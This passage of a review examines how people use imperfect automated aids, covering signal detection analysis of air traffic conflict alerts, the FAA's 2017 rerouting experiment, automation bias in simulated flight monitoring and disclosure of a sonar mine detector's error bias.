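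Operators also have reason to doubt alerts when conflicts are rare. Rein and colleagues analysed an engineering test that used recorded traffic from the Washington control centre. The best versions of the American aid caught about 91% of conflicts and flagged about 3.5% of safe pairs. An alert from such an aid multiplies the odds of a conflict by about 26, but about four in five alerts were false because so few of the pairs were in conflict. If misses and false alarms are equally serious and d′ is 1.5, the best criterion after such an alert is about 0.93, almost the same as for the unaided operator in the example. This aid separates conflicts from safe pairs better than the good aid in the example, but a controller would be wrong to accept its alerts as readily.

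### Pairs that are partly in conflict

The example treats every pair as either a conflict or safe. Fuzzy signal detection theory, the method that Masalonis and Parasuraman applied to air traffic data in 2003, drops that assumption. Masalonis and Parasuraman, writing with Hancock, had published the formulas in 2000. They give each pair a value s between 0 and 1 for how far it is a conflict, and each response a value r between 0 and 1 for how far it is a yes. One event can then be partly a hit and partly a false alarm:

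hit = the smaller of s and r

miss = s − r, or 0 if that is negative

false alarm = r − s, or 0 if that is negative

correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

The four values always add up to 1. The hit rate is the sum of the hit values for all the pairs divided by the sum of s. The false-alarm rate is the sum of the false-alarm values divided by the sum of 1 − s. The formulas for d′ and c then work as usual.

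In their air traffic illustration, s is 1 for a collision and 0.90 for two aircraft that pass exactly 5 nautical miles apart. It falls to 0.83 at 7 miles, 0.50 at 10 and 0.25 at 12, and reaches zero at about 20. Suppose two controllers each make ten extra reports after a briefing. The first reports pairs that pass 7 miles apart, and the second reports pairs that pass just over 20 miles apart. Under the conventional count, each controller has ten false alarms. Under the fuzzy count, the first has 8.3 hits and 1.7 false alarms, while the second has no hits and ten false alarms.

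If many of a controller's false alarms concern pairs worth watching anyway, this affects the best criterion as well as the scoring. The average false alarm then does less harm, which lowers the best criterion just as making a miss more harmful would. Halving the average harm of a false alarm lowers every criterion in the example by 0.46.

The difference is large in real traffic data from Washington, where Rein and colleagues report that the highest share of valid alerts was 20% by the conventional count and 35% by the fuzzy one. The fuzzy analysis also gave partial credit according to how much warning the aid provided.

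But the fuzzy score depends on a curve that somebody has to choose. A controller who doesn't report a pair that legally passes 7 miles apart is given 0.83 of a miss. Masalonis, Parasuraman and Hancock observe that two aircraft 8 miles apart can need urgent action in a busy sector full of climbing traffic, while a pair that will pass 6 miles apart in level cruise may not concern the controller at all. No single curve based on distance can account for both cases. They also warn that someone who may answer only yes or no can't get a perfect score on a pair that counts as half a conflict, so a controller who receives more borderline pairs will look worse than a colleague who receives clear ones.

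### How well people actually combine advice

Real people use good aids less efficiently than the ideal operator. Bartlett and McCarley showed 113 adults images made of blue and orange dots, in which one colour typically made up 52% of the dots, and asked which colour was more common. The participants did some trials alone and others with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew this figure, and they learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly.

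Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid, but they would have done better still by copying the aid without looking at the dots. This held across three experiments. In two of them, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, and in one of those, participants earned points for correct answers. Neither the number nor the points made a clear difference.

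The participants moved their criterion in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The best values of c were −1.19 after one answer from the aid and 1.19 after the other, and the participants' average values were −0.54 and 0.60. People also adjust too little in other signal detection tasks when researchers change the frequency of signals or the penalties for errors, a pattern Bartlett and McCarley call "sluggish beta".

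Their data fit a second account equally well, in which people sometimes adopt the aid's answer when they disagree with it, whatever their own evidence. The 2003 results also fit both accounts. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the sluggish-criterion account, because the other fits only if people's rates of adopting the aid's answer are spread evenly from never to always. They suggest a direct test. Someone who adjusts a criterion will overrule the aid mostly when their own evidence is strong, while someone who adopts its answers at random will overrule it equally often however strong that evidence is.

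The 2003 bias shift could have been operators correcting a sluggish adjustment of their criterion. Suppose the operator in the worked example moves the criterion only half as far as they should with the good aid. Their hit rate is 66%, their false-alarm rate is 2.5% and their accuracy is 91.2%. If a briefing then persuades them that the aid is good in normal traffic and they move the criterion the whole way, hits rise to 82%, false alarms to 4.2% and accuracy to 92.9%. A researcher would see more hits and false alarms, more agreement with the aid and hardly any change in overall performance. All of these changes would come from correcting an error, but the 2003 abstract does not show whether this happened.

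Operators may underuse automation most when it is highly reliable, which is also when a briefing would reassure them. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, gave 127 people aids of different reliability and tasks of different difficulty. Performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Participants relied too little on the better aids to get their full benefit.

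People also underuse automation in tasks other than judging dots on a screen. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people decided, with help from a recognition system, whether two photographs showed the same face. The aided participants consistently did worse than the system alone. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found that people used an aid suboptimally in a simulated security check. Experienced controllers may behave differently, since they know more about the task than these participants did and have more reason to trust what they see.

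### How reliable an aid has to be

An aid never makes an ideal operator perform worse, because the rule gives a useless aid no weight, but a poor aid can make real people perform worse. Two reviews tried to find the reliability below which this happens. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

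Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which were also in the earlier review. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, so that a large effect in a small study would count properly. Their line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where d is the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. It reaches zero at a reliability of 0.65. To see how firm that figure was, they drew a million random samples from their own data and fitted the line again each time. The 95% interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72.

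The interval is wide because only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossing point to estimate. Reliability also explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

Overall reliability is a poor guide to whether an aid is useful. In the worked example, an aid that never gave an alert would be correct on 80% of pairs, well above either threshold, but would give the operator no information. The American conflict-detection aid can fall above or below the thresholds, depending on whether it gets credit for every safe pair it left alone. Rein and colleagues put its best reliability in the Washington traffic at 96% with that credit and 19% without it.

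The thresholds fit the example in one way, since the degraded aid is right 68% of the time, close to both estimates, and even the ideal operator gains only one percentage point from it. People may follow the aid more than the ideal operator does, and if so they could easily end up worse off than with no aid. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people keep depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen so low that they would do better to ignore it. Together with the underuse of very good aids, this suggests that people adjust too little to an aid's quality, whether it is good or poor. Contextual reliability information could then help in both kinds of traffic, if it led people to depend on the aid more where it is good and less where it is poor.

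## The FAA's 2017 rerouting experiment

It is unclear from the 2003 abstract whether briefed controllers accepted more of the aid's judgements in all situations or only in those where it performed well. In 2017, Woroch and colleagues, including Masalonis, tested situation-specific training again for the FAA. This time they asked participants after every decision how much they had relied on the tool, so their reliance can be compared between conditions where the tool performed well and where it performed poorly.

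The task was also different. Participants did a simplified version of traffic flow management rather than looking for conflicts. In traffic flow management, planners steer groups of flights away from storms and congestion.

### Rerouting flights around a storm

Sixteen volunteers from an FAA research centre took part, none of whom had done this work before. Each worked through ten four-minute scenarios. In every scenario a storm had closed the planned route of five flights, and the participant chose one of six other routes for each flight. Each route had a score:

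score = 8.1 × (70 − weather) + 14 × (20 − own traffic) + 9 × (20 − neighbouring traffic) + 7.4 × (20 − delay)

Weather is a severity rating from 1 to 50. The two traffic figures forecast how many aircraft will be on the route in the participant's own airspace and in the neighbouring centre's. Delay is in minutes. Ten minutes of extra delay carries a penalty of 74 points, slightly more than the penalty for five extra aircraft in the participant's own airspace.

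To see these figures for a route, participants had to click on it and wait three seconds, so opening all six routes took at least 18 of the 48 seconds available for each flight. In eight of the ten scenarios, a recommendation tool marked one or three routes and displayed their figures immediately. Participants could then open the other routes or take a marked one without looking at the alternatives, which is the experiment's nearest equivalent to unquestioning acceptance.

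The tool had two levels of reliability. In reliable scenarios with a single recommendation, it marked the best route for four flights and the second-best for the fifth. In unreliable scenarios, it marked the second-best route for two flights and the third-best for three. "Unreliable" overstates how bad these recommendations were, because their average rank was 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.5 for random picks. When the tool marked three routes, they usually included the best one in reliable scenarios and never did in unreliable ones.

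Woroch and colleagues varied the workload with two side tasks. Participants watched a grid of airspace sectors and typed in three numbers whenever a sector turned red, and they sorted incoming messages. Low-workload scenarios had eight of these interruptions in four minutes, while high-workload scenarios had twenty, or one every 12 seconds.

### Three slides and a reference card

All participants heard that the tool's quality would vary between scenarios, so even the comparison group had a general warning. Half of the participants, the trained group, also saw three slides about when the tool would be good. According to the slides, airline dispatchers and air traffic staff had helped develop Algorithm X for eastbound flights from San Francisco to Denver, and others had helped develop Algorithm Y for westbound flights from New York to Chicago. Each algorithm was reliable in its own direction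 and unreliable in the other. The trained participants kept a card summarising the four combinations of algorithm and direction.

Both groups could see the algorithm and the direction before each scenario began. Neither fact alone predicted whether the automation would be reliable, because it was reliable in half of the scenarios for each algorithm and half for each direction. To make the rule harder to guess, the experimenters told the untrained group that the practice scenarios used "Algorithm P", a blend of the two algorithms.

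This was an easier test of contextual reliability information than the 2003 experiment, where controllers had to notice which aircraft had left their flight plans. Here the trained participants only had to look at the card, and its information was valid for all five flights. If people can adjust their reliance to the situation at all, they should be able to do so here.

### Why the slides gave no percentages

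Woroch and colleagues described the tool's reliability on the slides in words, without numbers, because of a laboratory study by Wiegmann, *Agreeing with Automated Diagnostic Aids* (2002). Some of Wiegmann's participants agreed with an aid about as often as they had been told it was right, a habit known as probability matching. With an 80% reliable aid, they agreed on about 80% of trials.

In a task with two possible answers, it wastes accuracy. A participant is right after agreeing with a correct aid or disagreeing with a wrong one. If the disagreements have nothing to do with the aid's errors, the expected share of correct answers is

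0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68%, against 80% for someone who always agrees. Four out of five random disagreements overrule a correct answer. With six routes to choose from, random disagreement would do slightly worse still, because someone who rightly rejects a recommendation must then find the best of the other five.

The calculation changes if people can tell when the aid is wrong. Bartlett and McCarley list Wiegmann's study among those that gave participants no access to the raw data, so its participants had no basis for choosing when to disagree. Someone who can see the data gains from disagreeing as long as more than half of the disagreements are justified. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants matched faces with the help of a system that was right 95% of the time. Eight participants corrected both of its errors but overturned two of its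 correct decisions, so they scored 95%, the same as eight others who accepted every decision. Fifteen participants got every answer right.

It is less clear that people match probabilities when they have evidence of their own. Bartlett and McCarley tested a version of probability matching in which the operator adopts the aid's answer with a probability equal to its reliability and otherwise uses their own judgement. In all three experiments, participants' sensitivity was close to what this model predicts, but the aid's answers shifted their criterion much less than it predicts.

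A group average can also look like probability matching when few individuals are doing it. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while an aid helped them find human figures in photographs. Over 100 trials, the students increasingly followed the aid without checking. By the last quarter, they did so for 54% of its alerts and 65% of its silences. These averages had been moving towards the aid's accuracy, which was 70% for alerts and 84% for silence. But by then, 31 of the 41 students were following either more than 90% or less than 10% of alerts without checking, and the two groups were roughly equal in size. Nobody had told the students how accurate the aid was, so the experiment does not test the effect of stating a percentage.

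Wiegmann's result is a good reason to explain what a percentage implies, but a weaker reason to withhold it, because verbal descriptions can also mislead. Someone told only that a tool is unreliable might ignore it altogether. In this experiment, they would have ignored a recommendation that was never worse than third-best when the tool marked a single route.

### A benefit only under high workload

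Averaged over all the scenarios with the tool, the trained group scored higher, but not significantly (p = 0.089). The two groups performed similarly at low workload (p = 0.703), but the trained group did better at high workload (p = 0.010), and the interaction between training and workload was significant (F(1,14) = 13.29, p = 0.003). A four-factor analysis tests 15 effects, so one or two will often fall below 0.05 by chance, but a p-value as low as 0.003 is unlikely to occur by chance even among 15 tests.

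Woroch and colleagues give a plausible explanation. With few interruptions, participants had time to open the alternatives and find a good route whether or not they knew how good the tool was. With an interruption every 12 seconds, they had to save time. Trained participants could do this by accepting recommendations in reliable scenarios, and they knew when to check the alternatives instead. If so, knowing where the tool is unreliable is most valuable to people who can't check everything. This fits the earlier worked example, where that knowledge was worth only one percentage point to someone who already made full use of the evidence.

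Two other results support this reading. The groups scored practically the same in the two scenarios without the tool (p = 0.942), so the trained group was not obviously more able. The groups also did not differ in accuracy on the side tasks, so the trained group did not achieve its better routes by neglecting those tasks.

A follow-up experiment makes the benefit much less certain. In *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, Woroch and Zingale (2019) tested whether hands-on instruction works better than slides alone. They gave the same task to eight new novices who had only watched slides, and compared them with the untrained group from 2017, who had also tried out the software between slides. Neither group had learned when the tool was reliable. The researchers expected the slides-only group to do worse, but it did better at high workload (interaction F(1,14) = 10.7, p = 0.006).

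Eight people who knew nothing about the tool's weak spots beat the 2017 comparison group in much the same way as the trained group had. Woroch and Zingale suggest that the newcomers may simply have been better at the task. The 2017 comparison group could just as easily have been unusually poor under pressure, in which case some or all of the apparent benefit of training came from a weak comparison. Woroch and Zingale report scores on a complacency questionnaire to show that the two groups were equally prone to overreliance, but the averages and standard deviations are identical to those of the two 2017 groups, so they are probably a copying error.

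The score differences were also modest. Woroch and Zingale put the possible range for a scenario at 2,895 to 4,425 points, and actual scores in their analysis ran from 3,975 to 4,325. Most participants chose good routes most of the time, which left little room for training to help.

### Better discrimination or more acceptance?

After each flight, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had relied on the recommendation. The untrained group gave about the same rating whether the tool was reliable or not. The trained group reported relying on it much more when it was reliable (interaction F(1,14) = 20.79, p < 0.001). Across both groups, the average rating was 4.11 in unreliable scenarios and 6.48 in reliable ones. If the untrained group's ratings hardly changed, the trained group's must have differed by about four points between the two kinds of scenario.

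Participants also rated how well the tool had performed, once after each scenario and again at the end of the experiment.

| | Reliable scenarios | Unreliable scenarios | Average of the two | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 7.19 | 4.03 | 5.6 | 7.13 |
| Untrained | 5.46 | 4.75 | 5.1 | 5.00 |

The trained group's ratings differed more between the two conditions than the untrained group's did (F(1,13) = 6.07, p = 0.028). They were 1.73 points higher than the untrained group's when the tool was reliable and 0.72 points lower when it was not. This resembles the pattern that would most favourably explain the 2003 findings.

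At the end of the experiment, however, the trained group rated the tool 7.13, almost the same as it had in the reliable scenarios alone, although half of the scenarios with the tool had been unreliable. The untrained group rated it 5.00, close to the average of its earlier ratings. Trained participants also said they had been more likely to use the tool's suggestions (6.56 against 4.81, p = 0.043). They reported more trust in the tool when asked directly (6.25 against 4.88), but that difference was not significant (p = 0.092).

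These final answers may mean that training made people more favourable to the tool in general, or that trained participants answered as people who knew when to use it. Someone with a reference card might call the tool good because they could avoid it when it was unreliable, and might think mainly of the reliable scenarios when asked how likely they were to take its suggestions. The answers fit either reading because the questions did not distinguish between the two conditions.

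The flight-by-flight ratings favour discrimination over general acceptance. If the trained group had accepted much more across the board, its average reliance should have been higher, but Woroch and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups. The route scores weakly support the same conclusion. General acceptance should have helped the trained group when the tool was reliable and hurt it when the tool was not, but Woroch and colleagues report no such interaction. With eight people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in general acceptance.

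As in 2003, all of this evidence about acceptance is self-reported. The briefing itself could have changed the ratings, because participants gave them before they saw the correct answers for that scenario. The word "rely" is also ambiguous. An untrained participant who opened all six routes and then picked the recommended one agreed with the tool but might reasonably say they had not relied on it.

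The untrained group rated the physical demands of the task, such as key presses, at 5.61 on a 10-point scale, against 2.77 for the trained group (p = 0.005). Both groups had the same number of side tasks, so the untrained participants may have given higher ratings because they opened more routes to check them. But a few extra clicks seem too small a burden to explain a difference of nearly three points, and the groups may have used the scale differently.

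Woroch and colleagues analysed only scores, response times on the side tasks and questionnaire answers. They could also have measured directly how participants chose routes, by recording how many alternatives each participant opened for each flight and whether they took a recommended route.

Workload may have made everyone rely on the tool more, but the reported figures are confusing. Woroch and colleagues call the increase significant (F(1,14) = 5.38, p = 0.036), yet their averages are 5.14 at low workload and 5.16 at high workload. A difference that small could be significant only if participants had shifted by almost identical amounts. The averages also don't fit the reliability results. Everyone did equal numbers of each kind of scenario, so the two workload averages should have the same midpoint as the two reliability averages, but the midpoints are 5.15 and 5.30. A high-workload average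 of about 5.45 would fix the mismatch, so a misprint is likely. At the end of the experiment, participants said they were more likely to take a suggestion when busy (6.63 against 4.75), and this was equally true of both groups.

### Routes instead of conflicts

The experiment can't show whether contextual reliability information makes people report more conflicts. Participants chose among six routes and never judged whether something was present or absent, so there were no hits or false alarms from which to calculate a criterion. A participant who picked the third-best route made a slightly worse choice, which can't be counted as a miss or a false alarm.

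The participants' choices could still have provided a related measure. In the scenarios with a single recommendation, each participant saw 20 recommendations, eight of which were the best route. Counting acceptance of a best route as a hit and acceptance of any other route as a false alarm would give a d′, which measures how well participants told good recommendations from poor ones, and a criterion, which measures how readily they accepted recommendations in general. Twenty judgements are few for one person, but pooling them over a larger group could separate better discrimination from a general increase in acceptance, which the questionnaires do not do.

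The participants were also novices, unlike the people who would use such a tool, and three in each group worked in the FAA's human factors laboratory, where they could well have known about research on overreliance. Woroch and colleagues expect experienced traffic managers to prefer solutions that have worked for them before, even when busy, and think training would have to convince them that the tool deserves trust in particular situations. The question matters in practice because Zingale and Woroch also wrote the FAA's *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (2019).

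Automated aids may help experienced operators less than novices. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid clearly improved detection by novices but made no measurable difference to certified screeners, who were much better to begin with. The difference between the two effects fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). If experienced traffic managers also gain little from the tool itself, knowing when it is reliable may help them less than it seemed to help the novices.

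## General warnings and contextual information in flight-monitoring tasks

The evidence about unquestioning acceptance in the 2003 and 2017 experiments came from participants' self-reports. Laboratory studies of instrument monitoring provide firmer evidence. Participants can see the right answer on a gauge, so researchers can count how often they follow a wrong prompt or miss a fault, and use an eye tracker to record how often they look at the gauge.

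### A warning that names no situation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students complete eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after 10 seconds if the student didn't respond.

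Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong advice, and said that the gauges and map were always accurate. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) adds that the experimenters described the aid as highly reliable but not infallible. The warning did not mention any situation in which the aid was more likely to fail.

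Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong prompt for six. The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), while the unaided students missed only 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong prompts (commission errors). Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

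Even so, the aided students did better overall. The table shows each group's average number of correct responses. The unaided group's figure for the wrong-prompt events is its total minus its other scores.

| What the aid did | Events | Aided students | Unaided students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Prompted wrongly | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
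| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students gained about 11 responses from correct prompts, but lost about two when the aid was silent and about four when its prompts were wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop being worth having once it mishandled about 20 events in 100 instead of 12. The unaided students' near-perfect score on the unannounced events is slightly inflated, because Skitka counted any response to those events, even a wrong one, as noticing them.

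The students had understood the warning. On average, they thought the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its advice was correct, while Skitka puts both figures at 94%. They underestimated the aid, so overconfidence in it is unlikely to explain their errors. They believed almost one prompt in five was wrong, yet they followed most of the wrong ones, even though a glance at an instrument they knew to be accurate would have exposed the mistake.

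Acting on the warning would have taken a lot of work, though. Four of the six unannounced events were gauge readings that lasted 10 seconds each, at unpredictable moments in 67 minutes of flying. To be sure of catching them, students had to look at the gauges at least every 10 seconds. The unaided students had to do this anyway, because they had 78 gauge events to find without prompts. Aided students who did the same would have caught four extra events, plus any wrong prompts they noticed.

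The aided students did not clearly benefit from looking less. They were no better at the joystick task than the unaided students, and they rated the work as equally difficult.

Among students who had the aid, those who thought it gave more wrong advice made fewer omission errors (r = −0.35) and commission errors (r = −0.44). Skitka's summary states the opposite, but the reported figures fit only this reading. The correlations don't establish that doubt made students check the gauges, because the students estimated the aid's accuracy after the flights. Someone who checks the gauges will catch more of the aid's mistakes and so think it less reliable.

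### Warning people about their own errors

Skitka's second experiment used the same task to test whether a better warning would help. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's advice against the instruments, and a second group that they must. They told a third group to check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

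| What the experimenters said | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the advice | 3.84 |
| You must check the advice | 3.31 |
| People make these two errors, and here is how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors reliably reduced how often participants followed wrong prompts, and the group that received it still followed 43% of them. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no reliable difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

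A likely reason for the difference is that operators get no cue to check when the automation stays silent, as they do when it gives a wrong prompt, so they have to stay careful for the whole flight. Operators therefore need contextual reliability information more when their tool tends to miss things than when it tends to raise false alerts.

It is also possible that the third group became less willing to act on any prompt, right or wrong. This bias shift would reduce commission errors without any extra checking. Counting the correct prompts each group ignored would help settle the question, because reluctant students would ignore more of them, while students who checked the gauge would still respond.

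Skitka also asked whether people who follow wrong advice have overlooked the instruments or have seen them and believed the computer instead. In a paper exercise, 70 students imagined that their flight computer indicated that one engine was failing while the gauges indicated the other. Skitka gave them a reliability percentage for each source and varied the percentages between questions. The students generally chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that commission errors in the simulator come from a failure to look at the instruments. The conclusion is plausible, but the exercise showed both readings to students who had nothing else to do, and students busy with a joystick task might weigh them differently.

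Aviation Today reports that professional pilots can make the same error. Before a simulated flight, researchers reminded pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the alerting system. When the system gave a false fire warning, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire.

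Those answers are a reason to be careful with the self-reports in the 2003 and 2017 experiments. The pilots described a sensible rule for using their instruments, but they had just failed to follow it. If controllers do the same, their answers to a questionnaire about acceptance partly reflect what they think they should do.

### Measuring checks by eye movements

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh and recorded where participants looked. They published it in Vincenzi's conference volume, *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004). Twenty-four people new to the simulation tracked a target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four engine gauges. Software normally corrected a faulty gauge. The experimenters told participants only that it would sometimes fail, in which case they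 had 10 seconds to correct the gauge by hand. Participants did not find out when they had missed a failure.

Each participant worked for two hours in 10-minute blocks, with 16 faults in each block. The software corrected 14 faults in every block for one group of six people and nine in every block for another. For the other two groups, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block.

The people with the consistently good software were the worst at catching its failures. Their software failed only twice in each block, and rare events are easy to miss. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the alternating groups caught significantly more failures even in blocks where their software also failed only twice.

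Eye tracking showed that the group with consistently good software also went longest between looks at the gauges. Someone who looks briefly every 20 seconds will see at most about half of the failures that last 10 seconds. Across all the data, longer gaps were associated with fewer detections (r = −0.57). But this correlation pools 189 readings from only 24 people, and much of it may just reflect the difference between the groups.

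All participants had heard the same general warning, but how often they looked depended on their experience with the software. People seem to have kept watching software that sometimes performed poorly, even while it was performing well. The warning may still have had some effect, but the experiment couldn't measure it because there was no unwarned group for comparison.

In the group with consistently good software, the gaps between looks grew over the first three blocks and then shrank towards those of the other groups, a change that did not show up in the detection scores. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this counts against complacency (poor monitoring of automation that seems dependable), because they would have expected complacency to appear after long exposure to good software. This group was also the least confident in its own monitoring, though the difference between groups fell just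 short of significance (p = 0.06). Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that its members suspected they were missing failures and began to look more often.

Trust ratings were a poor guide to which group was monitoring badly. They did not differ significantly between groups, although the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference. Across participants, however, higher trust was associated with fewer detections (r = −0.39) and longer gaps between looks (r = 0.34).

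Eye movements are better evidence of checking than a questionnaire, but a person can look straight at a gauge without taking in the reading. Looking less is also not necessarily a mistake. Over two hours, the consistently good software failed 24 times and the consistently poor software 84 times, so a look at the gauges was much less likely to catch a failure when the software was good. Bagheri and Jamieson follow the monitoring researcher Neville Moray in pointing out that even someone who looks at the best possible rate will miss some signals. They say that firmer conclusions about complacency would require comparing how often people look with that ideal rate.

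### Telling people when the automation will fail

Operators who know when automation is likely to fail can concentrate their checks on those times, or treat the information as a reason not to check at other times, but a general warning gives them no basis for doing either.

In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied automation whose reliability depends on the context, again using failure detection and eye movements. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that operators are more likely to become complacent with a highly reliable aid when they have no explanation of how it behaves. On this interpretation, contextual information directed people's checking, as Masalonis's briefing was meant to do.

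Detecting more failures does not necessarily conflict with the rise in unquestioning acceptance that Masalonis found, because a count of detected failures covers only the moments when the automation failed. People could stop checking almost entirely when the automation is reliable and still catch more of its failures.

Suppose an operator can look briefly at a set of gauges 120 times an hour, and each failure lasts 10 seconds. The automation has one weak context, which takes up a quarter of the hour and produces nine out of ten failures. An operator who doesn't know this looks every 30 seconds and catches a third of the failures. An operator who does know can look every 10 seconds in the weak context, which takes 90 looks, and every 90 seconds the rest of the time, which takes the other 30.

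| | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught in the weak context | 33% | 100% |
| Failures caught at other times | 33% | 11% |
| All failures caught | 33% | 91% |

The informed operator does far better than the uninformed one with the same effort. If they stopped looking outside the weak context, they would still catch 90% of failures while making a quarter fewer checks. On a questionnaire, they could truthfully say that they usually accepted what the automation did. However, they are only a third as likely as the uninformed operator to catch failures that the briefing did not predict, and they can't catch these at all if they have stopped looking. An experiment can't detect this disadvantage if the automation fails only where operators were told it would.

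The example also shows why contextual information may work better with gauges than with aircraft. The fault is obvious once an operator looks at a gauge in its red zone, but a controller in Free Flight may look at the right pair of aircraft and still be unable to judge them well without the aid.

In *Providing different levels of accuracy about the reliability of automation* (2022), Avril examined how precise reliability information should be. Participants supervised an automated task in a version of the multi-task flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson had used. The information they received about the automation's reliability varied in accuracy. They performed best when it included specific percentages. Avril concludes that accurate, useful information can make automation bias less frequent.

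This is some evidence against describing reliability only in words, as Woroch and colleagues did in the FAA's rerouting experiment to avoid probability matching. Someone who can see the instruments can use a percentage to decide how often to check them, and then use the readings to decide whether to intervene.

Avril's result concerns performance, which can improve for opposite reasons in a simulation with several tasks. People who knew the automation was often wrong may have watched it more closely and corrected it more. Those who knew it was usually right may have left it alone and used the time for their other work. Percentages would have been useful in both cases, but they would have led to more checking only in the first.

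Operators may check automation less when its stated reliability is high. In Avril's experiment, people who thought the automation more reliable also trusted it more. An earlier eye-tracking study by Avril, Navarro and Cegarra (2019), *The effects of information and action automation*, found that people watched an automated task less when the information it gave was highly reliable. Their workload ratings showed no effect of reliability. The study links this kind of automation with complacency, but it is also sensible to watch a reliable source less.

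## Telling users how a target-recognition aid errs

A sonar image can leave an operator unsure whether it shows a mine, even after a careful look. Free Flight traffic can leave a controller similarly unsure, whereas a gauge in its red zone is unambiguous. Military researchers have run several experiments on tasks like the sonar search, comparing users who know how the aid errs with users who don't. Because the researchers decide how many targets to show, they can calculate each user's criterion, which makes these experiments the closest tests of the bias shift that Masalonis reported.

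### A mine detector with two settings

Navies search for mines in sonar images of the seabed, often with software that draws a box around anything that looks like a mine. Because missing a mine is so dangerous, designers usually accept many false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether it helps to tell users which error the software is more prone to make, false alarms or misses.

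The 70 participants were young adults at a Canadian university, most of them women, and none was a trained sonar operator. Half of the images contained a synthetic mine. Participants clicked on the mine or on a box marked "NO MINE", and a click counted as a hit only if it landed close to the mine. Each participant judged 100 images with the aid at a low false-alarm setting, 100 with it at a high one, and two blocks of 50 without it.

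| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Empty images flagged, out of 50 | 6 | 12 |
| Alerts that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Silences that were right | 80% | 88% |

At both settings the aid was right on 83 images out of 100 and had a sensitivity of about 2. Only its own criterion changed, from about 0.20 to −0.29 at the high setting. At that setting, as with Wickens and Colcombe's more sensitive cockpit alert, a user should trust an alert less and the absence of an alert more.

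The experimenters told all participants that the aid was imperfect and that its makers could adjust how many false alarms it raised, and showed them an example of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. Before each aided block, they told one group which setting was in use and what percentage of false alarms to expect. The other group had to work this out from the images. Neither group learned during these blocks whether their answers were right.

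This is simpler than Masalonis's briefing because it describes a kind of error instead of a situation and applies to every image in the block.

The wording had problems, though. The script gave the aid's false-alarm rate as 24% or 12% of the trials, but those are percentages of the empty images. As shares of all the trials they are 12% and 6%, so anyone who took the script literally expected twice as many false alarms as there were. The script, as Knocton and colleagues print it, also described the aid as detecting fewer mines at the high setting and more at the low setting, which is the wrong way round. This may just be a slip in the article, but if the participants heard it that way, the informed group believed that the high setting was worse in both respects.

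### More trust, but no better detection

Knowing the false-alarm rate did not make people significantly better at finding mines. Both groups improved with practice, from 70% correct in the first unaided block to 84% in the second. With the aid, they scored 81% at the low setting and 82% at the high one. The aid did not help them once they had learned the task, and at the high setting their sensitivity was significantly lower than in the second unaided block.

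A person who is right 84% of the time and an aid that is right 83% of the time should together reach about 90%, if they make their errors on different images and the person gives the aid the proper weight. Participants did slightly worse than the aid would have done alone. Telling them about the aid's errors did not remove this inefficiency, which Bartlett and McCarley also found with coloured dots.

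Participants' confidence in their own ability followed the same pattern as their sensitivity. It was lowest in the first unaided block, and lower with the high setting than in the second unaided block. Disclosure did not significantly affect their confidence.

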